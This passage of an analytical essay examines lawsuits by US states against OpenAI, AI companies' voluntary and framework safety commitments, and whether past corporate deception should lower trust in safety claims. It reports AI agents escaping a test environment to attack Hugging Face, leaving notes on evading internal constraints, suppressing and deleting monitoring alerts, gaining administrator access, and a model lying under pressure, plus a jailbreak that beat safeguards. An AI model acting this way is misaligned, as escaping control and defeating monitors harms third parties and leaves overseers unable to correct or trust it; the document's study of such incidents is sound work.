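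The states also contend that ChatGPT's manner is deceptive. According to Boone's summary, they say it pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. Florida likewise alleges that ChatGPT's emotional language and use of "I" falsely suggest that it has human characteristics. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the particular sentences these users read, but that may not matter, because Florida's law forbids misleading practices as well as statements, and OpenAI decided how its chatbot would talk.

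Whether a chatbot's warm manner misleads someone depends on who is reading. Most adults know they are typing to a program. But when a practice is aimed at children, the FTC considers how a child would understand it, and a lonely 13-year-old might well take a warm reply as a sign that someone cares.

Some of the evidence on this point comes from OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and wrote that the update had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The states can use that statement as an admission, but OpenAI can use it to show that it found a fault, told the public and fixed it within days.

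Consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general seek civil penalties and an order to stop the practice. According to Boone, OpenAI answered the eight suits by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model. Tech Policy Press quotes the company as claiming "industry-leading age-specific protections" and reports that OpenAI wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. This reply is another safety claim, and it is carefully worded, because "industry-leading" protections only have to be better than competitors' protections, which may be poor.

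### California and the sealed test environment

California's suit is about a danger to people who may never have used ChatGPT. It arose from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped test agents. The California Attorney General says that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days.

Fifteen Republican attorneys general had already written to Altman on August 3. Their letter, signed first by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites press reports of earlier warning signs. One agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to get around OpenAI's internal constraints. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. Tests also produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, according to people familiar with the company's practices. If that is right, OpenAI's oversight was probably not constant.

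The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it could run those tests safely. Officials' descriptions of the incident also need checking. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that the company "released" an experimental model, but the model had escaped from an internal test.

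If the tests stopped, neither the company nor a regulator would know how dangerous a model was, and any claim that it was safe to release would have less evidence behind it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both decades older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

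The state says OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. This is again California's wording, so the case will depend partly on how well it matches what OpenAI said.

California alleges that, contrary to these assurances, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued despite evidence that its defences were too weak. In the weeks before the attack, according to the complaint, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Ignoring the signs and missing them are different accusations. If staff saw the signs and carried on, they knew that the test environment had failed to contain the agents. If nobody saw them, OpenAI was not monitoring as closely as it had allegedly said, though its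 executives may have sincerely believed it was.

California says that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July. The targets allegedly included code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information. Agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Boone adds that Bonta cited two OpenAI publications from the autumn. In one, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. In the other, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

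According to the state, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, since an agent opening a forbidden web page might count the same as one breaking into another company. The number of tests also matters, because 80 failures in 1,000 tests would be much worse than 80 in a million.

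OpenAI gave California the figure of 80 incidents, which complicates the state's complaint that the company withheld information. California says it received the total but not the details. It alleges that the company refused to describe "the full universe of incidents" and sent redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected ones. Investigators can't judge all 80 incidents from a few chosen by the company they are investigating.

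Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, Boone reports. Smalley adds that the state wants people's lost money returned and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000. But in a California case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, whose risks the company had played down, the courts counted misleading marketing materials individually, found about 240,000 violations, and imposed $302 million in penalties.

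An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Smalley replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The company pointed to its technical report on the attack, the independent report, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying and disclosing cases in which models act against its instructions or goals.

OpenAI is right that others share the problem, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests. This helps OpenAI answer a charge of carelessness, because courts often judge care partly by what others in the same business do. But it is a weak defense against a charge of deception, because if OpenAI knew that no laboratory could reliably contain its agents, it had even more reason not to promise that it could. Similarly, the reports are evidence that OpenAI is not hiding what happened in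 July, but they cannot make an earlier assurance true.

California and Florida use OpenAI's old warnings as evidence against it. OpenAI called the July attack "unprecedented", but California calls it "entirely foreseeable", partly because the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Florida cites a 2023 report in which OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 might give "advice on committing crimes". These warnings are fair evidence of what the company knew. They also help its defence, because it is harder to accuse a company of concealing a danger it described publicly. If courts give more weight to what the warnings show about the company's knowledge than to its openness, company lawyers may advise publishing fewer of them.

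### One sentence, examined as a court would

"ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is the best statement to test, because the exact words are in the record and OpenAI aimed them at parents. A court would first ask whether the sentence is specific enough to be false. The word "helps" weakens the claim, so a teenager's death would not by itself prove it false. "By default" is more definite. A parent would probably take it to mean that protections for teenagers are on without any setup by the family, which anyone can check by opening an account.

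Florida's allegations about ChatGPT accounts therefore matter more here than its descriptions of deaths. If a 14-year-old can open ChatGPT and get the adult version, the protections are not on by default for that child. OpenAI can respond that in January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and to apply protections to accounts that seem to belong to minors. But this doesn't verify users' ages, and it will miss some children. A judge or jury would have to decide whether a reasonable parent would have expected to be told that.

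The court would next ask whether the sentence was false when OpenAI posted it and while it stayed online. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its test in August 2025, before the parental controls existed, and Adam Raine had died that April. If OpenAI posted the sentence after it introduced the controls, the test and the death both involved an earlier version of the product than the one the sentence described. They would still show that OpenAI knew what could go wrong. Florida would have a stronger case that the sentence was false if it repeated the test on the version of ChatGPT that teenagers were using when OpenAI posted it.

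Materiality is the easiest part of Florida's case to prove. Parents care whether a product is safe for their children, and a company has little reason to advertise it as safe unless it expects the claim to influence them.

Intent matters for some counts and not others. Under Florida's consumer protection law, as under the FTC's standard, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, even if the speaker didn't intend to mislead anyone. The $10,000 penalties apply only to wilful violations, but a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. An honest but careless executive could therefore expose OpenAI to the full penalty.

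Fraud is harder to prove. Florida alleges in that count that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but only "has known" describes fraud. The state would need something like an internal message showing that OpenAI's staff knew the default protections did not work. Florida also says in general terms that consumers relied on the safety claims, but it does not name a Florida family that read the post and let a child use ChatGPT because of it.

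"Core to our mission" would probably fail at the first step, because it is hard to think of an experiment that would disprove it. OpenAI's web page says that safety is "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones", and is therefore core to the mission. Florida tries to make the phrase concrete by alleging that OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation instead of the months it needed. It also quotes an email to the board from Jan Leike, who led one of OpenAI's safety teams, listing the company's priorities in practice, with "alignment and safety coming third".

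If Leike was right, the web page gave an inaccurate picture of the company. But a court would probably call the phrase puffery, like Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, because OpenAI could repeatedly fall short of its mission without making the sentence false. Florida would do better to use the phrase as background, to show how a parent who had read it would understand the more specific promise about teenagers.

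The assurances in California's suit would probably pass the test for specificity, if OpenAI's original words were as strong as the state's paraphrase. California would not have to prove intent, because the Unfair Competition Law requires it to show only that the statements were likely to deceive the public. Materiality would be harder to show, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker runs internal tests, and the harm to Hugging Face did not come from believing an advertisement. Business customers may be an exception, since a bank that gives OpenAI's agents access to its systems has good reason to care how well the company controls those agents.

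This may be why California also alleges a public nuisance, which does not require a false statement. The state would have to show that OpenAI's conduct interferes substantially and unreasonably with a right the public shares. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance law to marketing a lawful product. If California won on nuisance alone, the public would learn that a court thought OpenAI's tests were dangerous, but not whether the company had lied about them.

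### What a settlement would leave unknown

A company facing suits like these usually first asks the judge to dismiss them. In ruling on that motion, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. The ruling would therefore not show whether OpenAI's safety claims were true. Evidence about the claims would come later, from internal documents, sworn testimony and a trial.

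Many cases settle before they get that far. If OpenAI settled on terms like those Pieces and Evolv accepted, it could pay, promise to change its advertising and deny the allegations. Each side could then describe the outcome as it liked. Parents would still not know how often the default protections failed, and people outside OpenAI and the attorney general's office might never learn what the 80 losses of control were.

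As in Anthropic's settlement with the authors, the public could not learn much from the size of the payment. Florida puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion. A penalty as large as Johnson & Johnson's would be less than 0.04% of that, and a company might gladly pay it to keep its engineers' messages out of open court, whether or not the messages were damaging.

The terms of a settlement could make up for some of this. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, it required them to open an archive of millions of pages of their internal documents. Researchers have used those documents to study what the companies knew about smoking while they were denying the danger. An attorney general who settled with OpenAI could likewise require it to publish its incident records, without any details that would help someone repeat an attack.

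## Safety commitments kept, missed and rewritten

Florida and California mostly accuse OpenAI of misdescribing the facts at the time. A safety commitment is a promise about what a company will do later, so it can fail in ways that a statement of fact cannot. Critics often call all of these failures lying.

Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release. If it announces that the experts have finished testing its latest model when its managers know they never started, it has lied about its current practice. If the managers had already approved a release schedule with no room for testing when they made the promise, they never meant to keep it. If they meant to keep it but released a model after three days of testing because a competitor's launch frightened them, they broke it. If they had instead published a new policy cutting the two weeks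 to three days, they would have changed the promise openly. And if the company had promised only "appropriate external testing", three days or even three hours of testing might count as keeping the promise.

The public can often prove a breach or an open change, because they need only the dated text of the promise and a record of what the company did. To prove a lie, an investigator must also find out what the speaker knew, perhaps from access logs and the messages of whoever wrote the announcement. Evidence that nobody meant to keep a promise may appear in budgets and plans from the time, or in private notes like Brockman's. Two readers can test a promise for vagueness in advance by each writing down what would count as breaking it. If their answers differ, the company will have room to argue later.

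### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, help people recognise AI-made images and sound, and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who stole them could run the model. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

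Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in the commitments' own words, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring journalism and leaks, and gave one point for each question where they found enough. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers name ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreements.

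The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did best on labelling AI-made images and sound, with an average of 92.2%. That average is inflated because companies that make no images or sound got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

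The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each got two-thirds of the points. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%.

These numbers measure public evidence, so a company that keeps a promise without disclosing it scores the same as one that ignores it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. It may even be prudent for them not to disclose security measures, because a detailed description would help a thief. OpenAI, for instance, got no point for detecting insider threats, but in February 2026 it listed "Insider-Risk programs" among its security work. It may have started them after 2024, or it may already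 have had them without disclosing them.

An average score of 53% does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A point can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They may behave better than the other companies, or they may just have more staff to write reports.

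Some of the promises were so vague that it is hard to show a company broke them. The companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, and Wang and colleagues had to invent a standard for each commitment. They judged that only Google and Inflection had empowered their trust and safety teams. Another reader could have passed all 16 companies or none, and the researchers question whether commitments this general mean anything.

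### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A safety framework is supposed to be more exact, but in February 2026 OpenAI and the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, disagreed about one line of OpenAI's framework, including whether it was vague.

GPT-5.3-Codex writes software and can work through long tasks as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated February 5, rates it "High" for cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had given no earlier model. A model is rated High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits cyberattacks, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help. OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule the ability out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests and had solved 80% of the scenarios on simulated networks, where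 the previous Codex model solved 53%.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists dangerous abilities, the risk each one creates, and the safeguards OpenAI must then have. A model rated High in cybersecurity requires security controls, protection against misuse by customers, and, before "large-scale internal deployment", safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, perhaps by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. Such a model could do harm inside OpenAI even if customers were prevented from misusing it.

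The Midas Project read the table literally. OpenAI had rated the model High and did not appear to have the misalignment safeguards, so in the group's view it had broken its own rules. The group believed OpenAI had therefore also violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

OpenAI had already answered this in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that indirect tests had shown this and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed it.

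The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table's risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities might get around sandboxing and monitoring, and so undermine the company's control of every other danger. The safeguards column contains no such condition. There is some case for OpenAI's reading, because a safeguard presumably exists to deal with the risk beside it, and if the risk requires autonomy, the safeguard might too. A second table adds a little support. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in any category, which suggests that OpenAI was thinking of the two abilities together.

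The framework also lists arguments that OpenAI might make in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, so OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.3-Codex would more naturally have gone in such a report, with evidence, than in a note explaining why the safeguards did not apply.

The evidence on autonomy was also mixed. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In OpenAI's favour, the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of its ability to plan and run multi-stage attacks. But testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on hard hacking problems for tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's simulations, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used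 it to get into the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

Several outsiders thought the text was clear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's write-up of the affair and the Midas Project's own account, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed. All of them are critics of the company or campaign for stricter rules, but the table is public and a plain reading of it supports them.

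If OpenAI's critics are right, the company broke a promise, though it hardly lied. It admitted in the system card that it reviewed the model's work in internal use only afterwards, which would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks. A company trying to hide a breach would not have published that. The Midas Project's best point is that, even if the promise was unclearly worded, OpenAI could have corrected it before the release, but instead explained what it had meant in the same document that announced the model.

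Nobody with authority has settled the matter. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Its later investigation and lawsuit arose from a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face.

The July attack made the February argument look less like a quibble. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The escape of a different model proves nothing about GPT-5.3-Codex, but in February OpenAI had also gone without a safeguard because of its own estimate of what a model could not do.

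The Midas Project made another, wider accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. Its risk categories include loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It did publish ratings under the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the older framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer one explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

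This accusation leaves less room for interpretation, because anyone can check whether the system cards list the tiers. OpenAI could still reply that it assigned the tiers but never promised to publish them, which would lead to another dispute about wording.

### Anthropic, Google, xAI and an older OpenAI pledge

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to having certain safeguards ready before its models reached certain abilities, and to pausing if it could not. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, openly dropped the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make such a commitment alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

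Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less familiar reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to the pressure. His argument is serious, because a rule that makes bad test results ruinous gives a company a motive to avoid finding them, and the public might learn more from honest tests under a weaker rule. But he was also in effect admitting that the promise was hardest to keep when a system might have the capabilities it was written to address.

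The change made Anthropic somewhat less credible to people who had praised it. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, commends Anthropic's detailed framework and commitment to outside audits. It also urges the company to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" and "restore credibility of commitments".

Gallagher also criticizes the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 just before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, this legally binding document is thin and leaves much to the company's discretion, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary. A company might defend this arrangement by saying that it will hesitate to write down ambitious goals if it can be fined for missing them. But a reader who sees the detailed policy and hears that the law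 now makes companies follow their frameworks could easily conclude, wrongly, that the law covers that policy.

Google has released models before publishing their safety documentation. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card about three weeks later. The company said that it had already tested the model for safety and would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It justified the delay by calling the release experimental, even though paying subscribers, and soon everyone else, could use the model in the meantime.

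A dispute in February 2026 was potentially more serious. Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems, and it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed in its safety framework to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

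If that inference is right, Google's first answer was false, and giving a false answer about which model people are using is worse than publishing a document late. But the timing of two releases does not prove the inference, and a spokesperson can repeat a mistake in good faith. Google's engineers could settle whether the inference is right by naming the model.

xAI missed a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, but according to Gallagher it consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came out in August, six months late. Gallagher gives no explanation from xAI for the delay.

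The fuller version contained an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own than in one that only talks. xAI broke the rule unless it had a written exception for coding models.

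xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. A model that honestly improved could land there, and so could one that the company trained until it passed. An exact number makes a breach easy to spot, but it also gives the developer something to aim at.

In its best-known pledge, made in July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to the problem of keeping AI much smarter than people under control. Sutskever and Leike led the team assigned to this work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Press reports that month, citing people familiar with the team, said that it never received anything close to 20%. Altman agreed with Leike that the company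 had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

OpenAI never published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, so outsiders could not calculate the 20% it had pledged. The pledge also covered four years, until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle have done very little for three years and still claimed to be on schedule. The team's disappearance is good evidence that the company gave the work less priority than it had announced, but it does not show whether OpenAI meant the promise when it made it.

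### Promises that companies kept

The Midas Project looks for violations, and journalists rarely report that a company published a document on time, so cases like these cannot show how often companies fail to keep their commitments. To measure that, someone would have to list every commitment first and then check them all. Wang and colleagues came closest to doing this, but they could see only what the companies had published.

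Some promises have clearly changed what companies do. Sixteen companies promised to work on labelling AI-made media, and most of those that produce it have adopted common technical standards for labelling it. Anthropic's safety framework was a novelty in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 other developers that have since published one.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to get a point for sharing information with governments, because they had signed agreements that let a US government institute test their models. OpenAI also gave American and British government testers early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. In about ten hours, the British team wrote a single message that got past the safeguards on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI published this result in the system card, which suggests that it wanted more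 than the appearance of outside testing.

In August 2026 OpenAI faced a harder rule, its promise to halt development of any model that reached "Critical", the level above High, until it had specified strong enough safeguards. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when early tests suggested Astra might have reached that level in hacking, OpenAI said so publicly, paused some of the work and slowed the rest. The pause included about two weeks of the training that prepares a model for release. Whether this counts as a halt depends on what work OpenAI continued, but the rule did change what the company did.

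### When a revision becomes an evasion

Companies have a good reason to revise these rules. OpenAI points out that it first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models had the level of ability it was trying to plan for. Some of its early guesses were bound to be wrong. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it dropped the ratings "low" and "medium", which had played no part in its decisions, and moved the ability to speed up AI research from a broader category into its own. It would also be foolish for a company to adopt strict rules if it could never correct them.

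The same defence could excuse any retreat, so it matters how a company makes the change. A revision is more credible if the company makes it before knowing which model would trigger the old rule. OpenAI's explanation of what it had meant about autonomy doesn't meet this standard, because it came with the model it was needed for. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment without announcing that any particular model had triggered it, although Karnofsky's remarks about pressure suggest that people at the company could imagine a model doing so soon.

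People who relied on an old rule should also be able to see that the company has dropped it. OpenAI attached a list of changes to its 2025 framework, which included moving the risk of AI persuasion to other policies, so critics knew about that decision and could object to it. Anthropic also numbers the versions of its safety policy. But if Gallagher is right about Deep Think, Google changed the model without telling its users, so they had no reason to ask for new evaluations.

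The reason a company gives for changing a safety rule also matters. If a test turned out not to predict harm, that is a reason to think the rule requiring it was mistaken. The fact that competitors don't follow a rule may be a good business reason to drop it, but it doesn't reduce the danger. OpenAI tried to deal with this in advance in its 2025 framework, which allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. An exception with conditions written down beforehand is more trustworthy than one made when the company needs it, but much still depends on OpenAI's judgement because it decides whether the conditions are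 met.

When a company changes a safety commitment, the most telling evidence is often who gains. Anthropic's revision freed it from a pause that could have cost it a great deal of money, so readers are entitled to ask for better reasons than they would for a change that burdened the company. OpenAI's new monitoring rules of August 2026, by contrast, require it to check its most capable models continuously during much of their training, which uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI adopted the rules after a public disaster and while under investigation, but they clearly weren't a way to escape an inconvenient rule.

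OpenAI has been slower to update its written safety framework than its safeguards. In the 2025 framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewriting was still under way on August 18. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical while still linking to the April 2025 version. The same post described stronger safeguards for Astra, but outsiders had only that post, not a settled rule, to check them against. The delay did not break a promise, because OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to update the framework in time.

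## The argument from misconduct to disbelief

Critics of AI companies often argue from a company's record to its latest assurance. DT Next's *Moral hazard*, an opinion piece about OpenAI's claims on erotica in ChatGPT, grants that the company wants its products to be safe. It argues that users still need more than OpenAI's word, because the company has ignored well-known risks before. Set out in full, the usual argument runs:

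1. The company deceived someone.
2. A company that deceives in one matter is readier than other companies to deceive in another.
3. Outsiders cannot check the safety claim for themselves.
4. So the claim deserves less belief than it would if the company had a clean record.

A company's honesty matters when it says that its test network is sealed, because its word is most of the evidence. Textbooks on reasoning traditionally treat an attack on the speaker as a fallacy because an argument should be judged on its merits, but here the company is giving testimony rather than making an argument. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, note that even specialists in fallacies increasingly accept some arguments about sources as reasonable. Someone can accept that dishonest conduct is a reason to trust a safety claim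 less and still think that the claim is probably true.

### Whether the company deceived anyone

Much of the evidence that AI companies have deceived people consists of accusations. A guilty plea, like that of Kubient's chief executive, is nearly conclusive, and a judge's finding after a trial is almost as strong. A settlement in which the company admits nothing doesn't establish whether it deceived anyone. A complaint gives one side's account, and the California Attorney General alleges the facts in the suit against OpenAI only "based on information and belief".

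Allegations can damage trust even when they are unsubstantiated (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007, *Silence Speaks Volumes*). Kennedy and Schweitzer (2020), in *Building trust by tearing others down*, found that an accusation lowered trust in its target. It also raised trust in the accuser if observers thought the accuser wanted to defend a moral norm and had no ulterior motive. Rivals and litigants therefore have a reason to present a commercial dispute as a moral one. Musk owned a competitor when he sued OpenAI, and an elected attorney general may gain votes from a popular lawsuit.

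An accuser's motives are a good reason to discount the accuser's word, but not documents or other people's testimony. Brockman's private note reads the same whoever submits it to a court. A rival with money and a grudge may also be the only person willing to spend years making such a note public. Accusations alone are weak evidence, but American courts can penalise lawyers who file claims without any factual basis, so a detailed complaint is worth more than an anonymous post.

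Some of the conduct that critics cite was not deception. In *What should we learn from OpenAI's mistakes and broken promises?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that OpenAI probably took millions of documents without permission, that Murati dodged an interviewer's questions about the source of the training data for Sora, a video model, and that Altman appears to have misled senators about his holdings in OpenAI. Taking documents without permission, like Anthropic's downloading of pirated books, may be wrong but need not involve a lie.

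The copying could also support an argument that does not depend on deception. A company that ignored the law because obeying it was slow and expensive might skip a safety test for the same reasons. This worry is reasonable, but the copying is weak evidence for it, because engineers who think copyright law is mistaken may still take a test for biological weapons very seriously.

The complaints about Murati and Altman do concern candour. If Marcus is right about them, their conduct fits what *Honest Behavior* (Cooper, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes as departures from honesty that fall short of lying, such as dodging questions, leaving things out and making true but misleading statements. A record of half-truths may be more useful for judging safety claims than a record of outright lies. Lawyers check a system card before a company publishes it, so an outright falsehood is unlikely to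 survive, but a misleading omission easily could.

### Whether one deception makes another likelier

American courts once answered this question with the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". Justice Joseph Story wrote in 1822 that courts were bound to apply it to a witness who had lied deliberately. Courts have since made it optional. The Ninth Circuit's *Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, allows jurors who think a witness deliberately lied about something important to reject everything the witness said or to accept the part they think is true. New Jersey Courts give jurors the same choice in their model instructions and tell judges not to use the old phrase.

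Some evidence suggests that past dishonesty predicts further dishonesty. Among American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015, those with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. But only about a third of those with a record had offended more than once.

*Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior* (Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett, 2015) examines the backdating of stock options. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. If the company pretends to have granted it on an earlier day, when the shares were cheaper, the executive makes more money at the shareholders' expense. The paper identifies 249 chief executives who appeared to have benefited from backdating systematically between 1992 and 2009, about five times as many as chance would produce. Of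 these executives' firms, 8.82% engaged in fraud, compared with 2.94% of other firms of similar size in the same industries.

That threefold difference supports the premise that deception in one matter makes deception in another more likely. The premise has limits, though, since more than 90% of the suspect executives' firms were not found to have committed fraud. Both kinds of misconduct were also financial, and the study did not cover whether the same firms misled anyone about the safety of their products.

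A company may well be honest about some subjects and dishonest about others. *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?*, an opinion post, argues that OpenAI tailors its message to each audience, telling recruits that it will probably build AI that transforms the world, regulators that it is making nothing dangerous, and investors that safety will cost little. If that is right, a false statement to investors is mainly evidence about the honesty of other statements to investors. Departments differ too. A copywriter who inflates an accuracy figure may never have met the engineers who test models for dangerous abilities, and some of those engineers may have joined because the dangers worry them.

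The best reply is that the copywriter and the engineers work for the same executives. Those executives approve the advertisement, the system card and the release date, and they lose money if any of them is late. California blames this kind of pressure for the attack on Hugging Face. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. If pressure to ship leads one team to exaggerate and another to cut its tests short, the exaggeration is evidence about the tests, even though no single person was responsible for both.

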